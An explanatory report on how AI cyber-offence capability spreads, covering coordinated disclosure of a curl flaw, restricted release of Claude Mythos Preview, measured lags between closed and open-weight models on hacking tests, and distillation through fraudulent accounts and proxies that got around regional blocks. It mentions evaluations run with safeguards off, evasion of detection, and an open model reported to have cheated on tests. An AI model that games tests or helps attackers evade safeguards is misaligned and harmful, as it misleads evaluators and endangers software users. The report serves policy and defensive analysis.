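# Slowing the Spread of AI Cyber-Offence Capability: Access Limits, Disclosure and Patching

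## Vulnerabilities, fixes and what it means for the capability to spread

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data, crash a service or take control of a machine. Finding them used to take rare skill, and turning one into a working attack took even more. Since early 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) models have done both at a scale that only a few expert teams could approach before. AI companies, security researchers and the maintainers of widely used programs disagree about whether anyone can slow the spread of this ability, and about how much trying to do so hinders defenders.

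### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, don't give an attacker that ability. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, public guidance from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term by the breach of a security policy, which may be written or implied. An implied policy is open to interpretation, and maintainers and researchers do disagree over whether particular flaws count.

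An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. Turning a known flaw into an exploit can take weeks of expert work, and this delay has always slowed attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no available fix, while an N-day has a public fix that some users have not yet installed.

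Vulnerabilities are identified by numbers from a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An authorised organisation, often the maker of the software, assigns a number and publishes a CVE record under it. The number doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. The CVE Program (2020) classes records as reserved, published or rejected. A number can be reserved before its record is published, so people handling a secret flaw can already refer to it by number.

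An upstream project writes a program, and downstream companies and volunteers build it into the operating systems, phones, cars and other programs that people use. Each downstream company or group of volunteers has its own update schedule.

Customers can use a closed AI model only through its developer's service, which runs on servers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the model privately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out that the operator of a closed model controls access and can add content filters, whereas people can share and modify an open-weight model without oversight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall such a model once its developer has released it, which matters a great deal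 for any attempt to delay the spread of capability.

### One ordinary vulnerability, from discovery to installation

curl is a free program, with a code library called libcurl, that moves data across networks. Phones, televisions, cars and servers all run it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, counted over twenty billion installations.

By mid-May 2026, Joshua Rogers of AISLE, a company that searches source code with its own AI system, had found a flaw that could make curl leak a password. The flaw, CVE-2026-8926, involves a file of stored login details used together with a web address that names a user, as the title of curl's *password leak with netrc and user in URL* (2026) indicates. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, put the median age of curl's flaws when reported at over six years, and one flaw from the same summer dated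 from March 2001.

The next step is to check the flaw. A careful finder reproduces it before sending a report, and the maintainers then judge for themselves whether it is real, new and serious. This is called triage. curl's maintainers had triaged a different report a few days earlier, which an outside user of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had produced for them. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of digging, Stenberg and his colleagues kept one, which they rated low in severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covers, and the last was an ordinary bug. Mistakes at this stage can do damage. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a later batch of 45 reports from an Anthropic scanner, one of which proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

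Rogers's report reached the curl project on 14 May, according to the timeline in curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026). Rogers and the project then followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, and the parties publish the details later under agreed rules. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. Stefan Eissing wrote the patch, and the project merged it into curl's source code, which programmers call landing a patch. Anyone can read curl's source code, so a landed patch is public even before a released version contains it. However, a reader would have had to pick this one out from the 531 changes that Stenberg (2026) counted in the next version.

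On 17 June the project gave a private mailing list for operating-system distributors a week's notice. On 24 June, 41 days after the report, it released curl 8.21.0 and published its advisory. The release fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, the most in curl's history. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) lists four of them as medium severity and fourteen as low.

Downstream projects then had to take up the new version, which can take only days. Stenberg (2026) announced the previous release, curl 8.20.0, on 29 April, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:12916* (2026) added it to one of the company's Linux product lines on 2 May. Other products take longer, and some of their owners do not know they are affected because, as the curl maintainers warn, many applications use libcurl without advertising it. Finally, each user or administrator has to install the update. For those who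 could not upgrade, the maintainers suggested applying the patch to their existing version or giving up the stored-login file. Their timeline ends on 24 June, since nobody can say when the last vulnerable copy will disappear. Attackers do not seem to have made much use of curl's flaws so far. SecurityWeek knew of no public report of a successful exploit.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Public awareness comes before deployment because users have to hear of a fix before they can install it. This means attackers hear of the fix at the same time as users.

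### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, or flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. According to the company, the model worked almost entirely without human steering.

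Other models could already find flaws, but this one stood out for what it could do with them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an account from inside Anthropic, reports that staff worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the components of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It justified the hurry by forecasting that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. By October 2026 Anthropic was also offering its strongest models to vetted security professionals.

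Stenberg concluded from the single confirmed flaw in curl that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and that it found issues no more advanced than earlier AI tools had. He added that he could speak for only one codebase, and curl is among the most heavily audited in existence, so a large difference would be hard to see there. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported a broader challenge from AISLE, whose researchers found that small, openly available models could also detect the flaws in several of Anthropic's published examples. However, the researchers had picked out the relevant pieces of code beforehand. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was locating the weak point among millions of lines and then proving that it leads to a real exploit. The programmer Simon Willison thought the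 risk credible and the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", but some open-source developers wanted every defender to have the model.

### Capability, findings and exploits

People on both sides of that dispute speak of "the risk spreading", and the phrase covers three things that travel by different routes.

The capability depends on both a model and the software that splits a codebase into pieces, runs the model on each and tests the results. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos Preview if used by people with more skill, careful prompting and better tooling. The curl case also suggests this, at least for finding flaws. The scan with Mythos Preview found one confirmed vulnerability, and within weeks other researchers, including AISLE's, had reported most of the eighteen that the project fixed in June. AISLE (2026) credits Stenberg's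 own post with prompting that research, though AISLE sells such searches and benefits from the comparison.

A finding, meaning knowledge of one particular flaw, can spread through a leak, a publication or independent discovery by someone else. To guard against leaks, Anthropic keeps most of its findings secret until maintainers have had time to respond. Meanwhile, it posts a hash of each finding on its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later receives the text can check that it matches. This lets the company prove afterwards what it knew without passing the finding on.

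Exploits can spread to people who could not have written them. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Others built some of that code into WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The attacks did not depend on the vulnerability being secret, since WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

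A finding or an exploit becomes less useful to an attacker as more machines receive the fix, and useless once all of them have it. Fixing a flaw leaves the capability itself intact, so whoever has it can look for another flaw. If the capability comes from an open-weight model, anyone may have it permanently.

Access limits restrict the capability by controlling who can use a model, but they do nothing about exploits that somebody has already published. Disclosure and patching mainly affect findings and exploits. Disclosure determines who learns of a flaw and when, and patching reduces the number of machines on which that knowledge is useful. The main questions are therefore whether anyone can delay the spread of the capability, and for how long, and whether disclosure and patching reduce the harm or add to it as the capability spreads.

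### A public fix

Releasing a fix for a vulnerability protects those who install it, but also helps attackers. They can study the fix to learn where the flaw was, then target those who have not installed it yet. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug".

Exploiting a known flaw used to take longer. Of 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit, and most users could update in that time. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for part of the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. The models received nothing that an outsider would lack. One of them, Mythos Preview, produced eight exploits in roughly twelve hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds fixes to its public source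 code before releasing them to users, and the median wait for these flaws was 19 days. An attacker who had the model on the day the relevant fix was added to the source code would have had that first exploit 18 days before users could install the protected version.

Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, but the model still built eight exploits from 21 fixes to the system's core. All eight would have been ready before the first machines received the update through Microsoft's managed service. That service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

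The model's own developer ran these tests, and some of the conditions favoured the model. The Firefox trials targeted one component, not the whole browser. An attacker would also need time to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, which the experiment did not measure. Even so, the differences between models matter for access limits. With their safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 built two of the Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Withholding the strongest model therefore removes most of the speed but leaves some of it generally available.

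Capability, findings and exploits are distinct but linked. Publishing a fix spreads the finding to everyone at once, but it doesn't give anyone a model or an exploit. How soon a reader can turn the fix into an exploit depends on the capability they have access to, so slowing the spread of capability also slows the conversion of fixes into attacks. A three-week wait for a browser update is tolerable if only a few vetted users have the strongest models, but if anyone can run them, the wait gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users receive the update.

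Keeping a fix secret would leave the flaw in every copy of the software, and anyone who rediscovered it could attack all users, not just those slow to update. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* argues that knowledge of a vulnerability helps attackers specifically when the people running the software have no way to remedy it. A browser that updates itself in the background can receive a fix soon after it is published. But the owner of a hospital device or factory controller may be able to update it only during fixed maintenance windows, so a fix can be public for months before it is installed, and attackers can read it from the first day.

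## How long the capability takes to become widely available

At some point anyone may be able to download a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Researchers measure this delay as a capability lag, the time between the release of the first closed model at a given level and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. They count to the open-weight release because the developer can no longer control who uses the model after that.

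### Computing the lag

To compute a lag, a researcher needs a test, run under the same rules for every model, and a list of release dates. Let L be a score on that test. Then

lag(L) = T_open(L) − T_closed(L)

where T_closed(L) is the release date of the first closed model to score at least L, and T_open(L) is the release date of the first open-weight model to do so.

One way to use the formula is to start from a closed model such as Mythos Preview and wait for an open model to match its score. Until one does, we know only the minimum lag, which grows by a day every day. The other way is to start from the newest open model and find the earliest closed model that scored as well. This gives a number immediately, and the main estimates use it, but it covers only levels that open models have already reached. If closed models suddenly jump ahead, this figure can stay at four or five months even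 though no open model is close to the newest closed one.

The measured lag also depends on which release dates are used, and the choice can change it by weeks or, for a closely held model, by months. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered its model Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. Only publishing the parameters counts as an open-weight release. For a closed model, the lag can be measured from when a few dozen organisations get access, as they did with Mythos Preview, or from when the public does.

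### AISI's study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, but it first published a comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them using short tasks that each require a particular skill and long simulated attacks on whole networks.

The 70 short tasks covered finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text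 that a model reads and writes, per attempt. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI used only these 70 so that it could compare the new models with older ones.

In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the strongest closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, not just on the easy tasks, although eight expert tasks are too few to say much about the top level. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from another Chinese company, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI ran the full suite with a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

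The network, called The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even when it was released. By the definition above, V4-Pro's lag on this test is therefore at least seven months. AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro.

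AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, which a person steering it could more easily help with.

The lag between open and closed models appears to have shortened. In AISI's internal evaluations, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months. From then until February 2026, open models narrowed the gap even though closed models were improving quickly. The earlier figure is harder for outsiders to check because AISI had not published a comparison of this kind before.

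The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The runs were the same length, but the models made different amounts of progress, and V4-Pro got the least far. The per-task comparison is fairer because AISI counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. A low price lets someone repeat an attempt that works only occasionally, but it doesn't help much if the model stalls at the same step every time.

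AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, for example by tuning the software around them. People who download a model can do that tuning and train the model further, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. This affects how well the scores reflect real-world ability more than it affects the lag, because open and closed models faced the same easy conditions. The tests could still have missed a difference between them, because nobody measured which models are better at avoiding detection.

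### Later tests

The next widely cited figure was at the long end of AISI's range. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the estimate, dates it to 16 October 2026 in its running summary, *Open-weight models*. The score comes from Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of an index that combines many test results into one number. On the general version of the index, Epoch AI had found in May that the best open models trailed by an average of four months. The two figures cover different times and models, but they suggest that cyber skills reach open models somewhat later than general ability does.

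Another estimate, for Z.ai's older GLM-5, falls in the middle at 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI's summary of a paper that Jack Clark had discussed in his newsletter. The study measured a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take a person. Ten offensive security professionals helped to estimate those times for 291 tasks, and the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. This method makes results from different benchmarks comparable, but it depends on how well a few people judged the times.

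Other tests show which parts of the skill open models have acquired, but not their lag in months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026) reports the results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and records how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 must have earned its score through partial credit, because it never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run code of their choice on the target. The most cyber-capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

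On the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished all the steps in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. The chance of exactly one success in ten runs is about 23% for a model with a 3% success rate and about 12% for a model with a 30% success rate. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directed it to and had already given it access to them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the parameters under a custom licence.

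Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers and governments, evaluated GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular called this its strongest result for any open-weight model and said it followed a progression the firm had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

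In the autumn the evaluation company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI makes available only to trusted partners. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of WIRED's reporting, describes two simulated company networks. In the simpler scenario the models had to get in through a public website, and in the harder one they had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the goals and the DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21.

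The Geek, a Russian site, adds that the percentages are averages over the two scenarios. If both count equally, OpenAI's model would have completed about 75% of the goals in the simpler one and DeepSeek about 78%. The open model's disadvantage would then lie entirely in the longer attack, which requires following a plan across two networks. This fits AISI's July finding that GLM-5.2 trailed by more on the network than on short tasks. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Nikil Ravi of Vals concluded that open models are starting to catch up with restricted ones, and Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, pointed out that defenders also benefit from the low price.

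Neither account identifies the DeepSeek model Vals used. Estimating a lag from the comparison would also require knowing which earlier closed model DeepSeek equalled. On a separate Vals AI leaderboard, apparently for a different test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 73.69% at a listed cost of $0.11, and a model called Daybreak Blue scores 72.98% at $3.97. The models ranked tenth to twenty-sixth are within about four percentage points of each other. A test that barely separates models will make almost any open model look about as capable as frontier models.

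### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in lag estimates comes from the timing of closed-model releases. An open model's lag is measured from the release of the closed model it matches, and those releases are months apart. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so an open model that would be about four months behind if it matched Opus 4.6 is about seven months behind if it falls just short. GLM-5.2's lag differed in this way between AISI's two kinds of test. A difference of two or three months between estimates can therefore reflect a small difference in skill.

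The estimated lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's index gives GLM-5.3, released in August, a lag of six to seven months, which puts it at the level of January or February 2026. AISI had already placed GLM-5.2, an older and weaker model, at the February level on its short tasks. GLM-5.3 did improve on its predecessor, since Irregular recorded a new high for open models and Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could solve some exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 could not. The more likely explanation for the mismatch is that the index measures a mix of skills on which open models do less well.

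Test conditions also vary. The joint agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, whereas the public gets versions with the safeguards on. The agencies' overall score for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone because of the way the model was hosted. To put models tested on different tasks on one scale, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based on only 41 tasks of one type.

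Memorised code may distort some of the scores. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. They found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs, Help Net Security reports. In some of those runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Closed models also do this, so it doesn't necessarily favour open ones. But the newer model in a comparison has usually had the chance to train on more recent code. Lag estimates always compare an open model with an older closed model that it matches, so some of the apparent catching-up could come from having seen the code in training.

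How many people can use an open model also depends on hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, though people can rent access from hosting companies. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. That estimate was for general ability, and the delay for cyber skills may be longer.

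### Dates for the Mythos Preview level

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, so the lag before this level of capability becomes widely available is counted from that day. OpenAI had a rival within weeks. AISI attributes some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April. The two models were only roughly matched. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, but these figures need some caution because the post wrongly credits the benchmark to CAISI.

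The general public got access next. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells with safeguards, became available again in the week before 7 July. Anthropic said at the time that it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared way to grade jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) by the harm they lead to. Public users of such a model get much of its ability but should not get help with attacks unless a jailbreak works.

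Several open models have a claim to be the first to match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, and the earliest is GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that, within days of GLM-5.2's release on 13 June, the security company Semgrep and the *Wall Street Journal* both found it roughly level with Mythos Preview at targeted vulnerability detection. AISLE had found something similar in April with even smaller models, when its researchers picked out the relevant code in advance. Detecting vulnerabilities in a limited piece of code seems to be the easiest part of Mythos Preview's capability to match. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

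The claim for Kimi K3 is based on The Last Ones, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview did in April. The claim for GLM-5.3 is stronger and is based on building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

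| Event | Model | Date | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | none |
| Rival closed model at a similar level | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | under a month |
| General availability of a strong Anthropic model with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | back on offer about 1 July 2026, after an earlier release | under three months |
| Open-weight match at targeted bug-finding | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 67 days |
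| First open-weight completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | parameters due by 27 July 2026 | about 111 days |
| Open-weight match at building exploits for V8 | GLM-5.3 | parameters due about 28 August 2026 | about 143 days |
| Open-weight match across a broad range of cyber tests | not established | not reached by early December 2026 on the published evidence | more than 230 days |

The evidence for GLM-5.3 comes from Anthropic. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of those tasks. Researchers using the model also found previously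 unknown flaws in a browser, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in network devices. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with eight hours of computation, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Anthropic sells closed models and published these results to argue that releasing GLM-5.3's parameters was risky, so it had a reason to stress the similarity. But other researchers have seen GLM-5.3 do the kind of work that made Mythos Preview notable. According to Epoch AI's summary of a 29 October report, the model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

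However, the October index put GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, and Irregular's model run ended with three of 13 scenarios. An open model therefore seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for one important browser component in a little under five months, but nobody appears to have shown an open model that matches it in all areas in nearly eight months.

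AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not show whether open models would repeat the April jump, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had matched all came from before it. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also rose above the earlier trend, Epoch AI wrote that the break made it hard to know how long open models would take to catch up. GLM-5.3 is the first real evidence on the question. On exploit-building, the lag stayed within the earlier range of four to seven months, but on the broader measure the lag for this level already exceeds seven months.

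### The frontier since April

By the time open models were approaching the April level, closed models were well beyond it. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no attack route planned by the designers, so a model has to discover its own way in.

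The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models had one goal, to gain administrative control of the research area, and received no hints about how to do it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

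Later models also worked faster. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The designers had spent five months on the network. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but the models still overtook them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

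The result has major limitations. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The models had no login details, but a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended. The network had no cloud services or real users, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Most importantly, Zero Energy had only automated protection, whereas a real company may have a security team that notices an intruder and shuts machines down.

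Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. Its score on evasion, the ability to avoid detection by a watchful security team, barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular also recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Skill at breaking in helped on AISI's network, which did not fully test evasion.

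Even so, open models are far behind closed ones on these tests. In December OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas in July the joint agencies had recorded one success in ten by an open model on the much easier network. The difference in ability left by a lag of a few months therefore depends on how much the closed models improve in that time.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to reach the level of Astra during 2027. He takes AISI's reporting to show that open releases trail by four to six months, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag would have open models catching up between January and March, while Epoch AI's longer estimate would mean March or April. But Haigh's forecast takes a lag that researchers measured on gradual progress and applies it to a jump of the kind AISI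 had said it could not predict. GLM-5.3's results on exploits support the earlier dates, while its position on the broad index supports later ones, and Haigh's forecast of 2027 allows for either.

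## The routes by which the capability spreads, and what could block each

How soon open models match GPT-6 Astra depends on how the capability spreads beyond the company that first had it. A rival can develop the same capability independently or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Thieves can copy a model's parameters, and people with only weaker public models can build better tools around them. A developer that gains the capability in any of these ways may then publish an open-weight model that anyone can download.

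### Independent development

Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester and bug hunter, quotes the company as saying that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a company can unintentionally build a model that can hack just by making it better at programming, which all the large AI companies are trying to do.

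OpenAI got part of the way within weeks with GPT-5.5 and, unlike Anthropic, put its model on general sale. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) passed on a description of it as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". That goes too far, on the essay's evidence. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on general hacking tasks, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one or two. (This seems to be a count of flaws, whereas the 14% given earlier for Mythos Preview is a share of attempts.)

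Z.ai closed much of that distance without building a new model. It made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and announced it two months after GLM-5.2. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared two earlier models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which share a base model. Only GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus at finding bugs, and Iozzo concluded that this later training matters more than a model's architecture. An open model that is fairly harmless at release could therefore gain the skill later if someone with the data, expertise and computing power trained it further.

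Little stands in the way of this route. US export controls on advanced chips make training more expensive, but the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, points to China's continued gains despite them. A company could also choose not to train its models to build exploits. That might hold back the most dangerous part of the skill, but its rivals could still train their models to do it. If Anthropic is right about where the skill comes from, the company's own models would also still gain some of it.

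### Distillation

Distillation lets someone copy a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. The copier sends a strong model thousands of carefully chosen questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them, which then approximates the original for a fraction of the cost. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's published count of the exchanges that three Chinese companies held with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. In April the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind.

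The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce in ordinary use. A company that checks accounts one at a time may see nothing odd, so it has to look for the pattern across thousands of them.

It is unclear how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". They did not prove it, Z.ai did not respond, and GPT-5.5 had been out for little more than two months at most. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think Kimi K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI has an incentive to blame copying.

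Hacking was not among the topics Anthropic listed. Moonshot's questions concentrated on agentic reasoning, coding and computer vision. But if cyber skill comes with coding skill, answers about ordinary code pass on some cyber skill too, and a filter that blocks only answers about attacks would miss those answers.

Companies can close suspicious accounts, block whole regions and share information with each other. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The copiers that Anthropic described had used commercial proxy services to get round its regional blocks. Restricting access to the model works better. Few people outside the selected organisations could query Mythos Preview, so rivals had few of its answers to learn from. This may be one of the less noticed benefits of withholding the model, and it ends when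 a comparable one goes on general sale.

Defences against distillation can also hurt honest customers. Anthropic built some into Claude Fable 5 without telling users, and AI researchers protested that it was hampering open-source research and misleading paying customers. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Visible safeguards are fairer to customers, but they also let copiers see what to avoid.

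### Theft of the parameters

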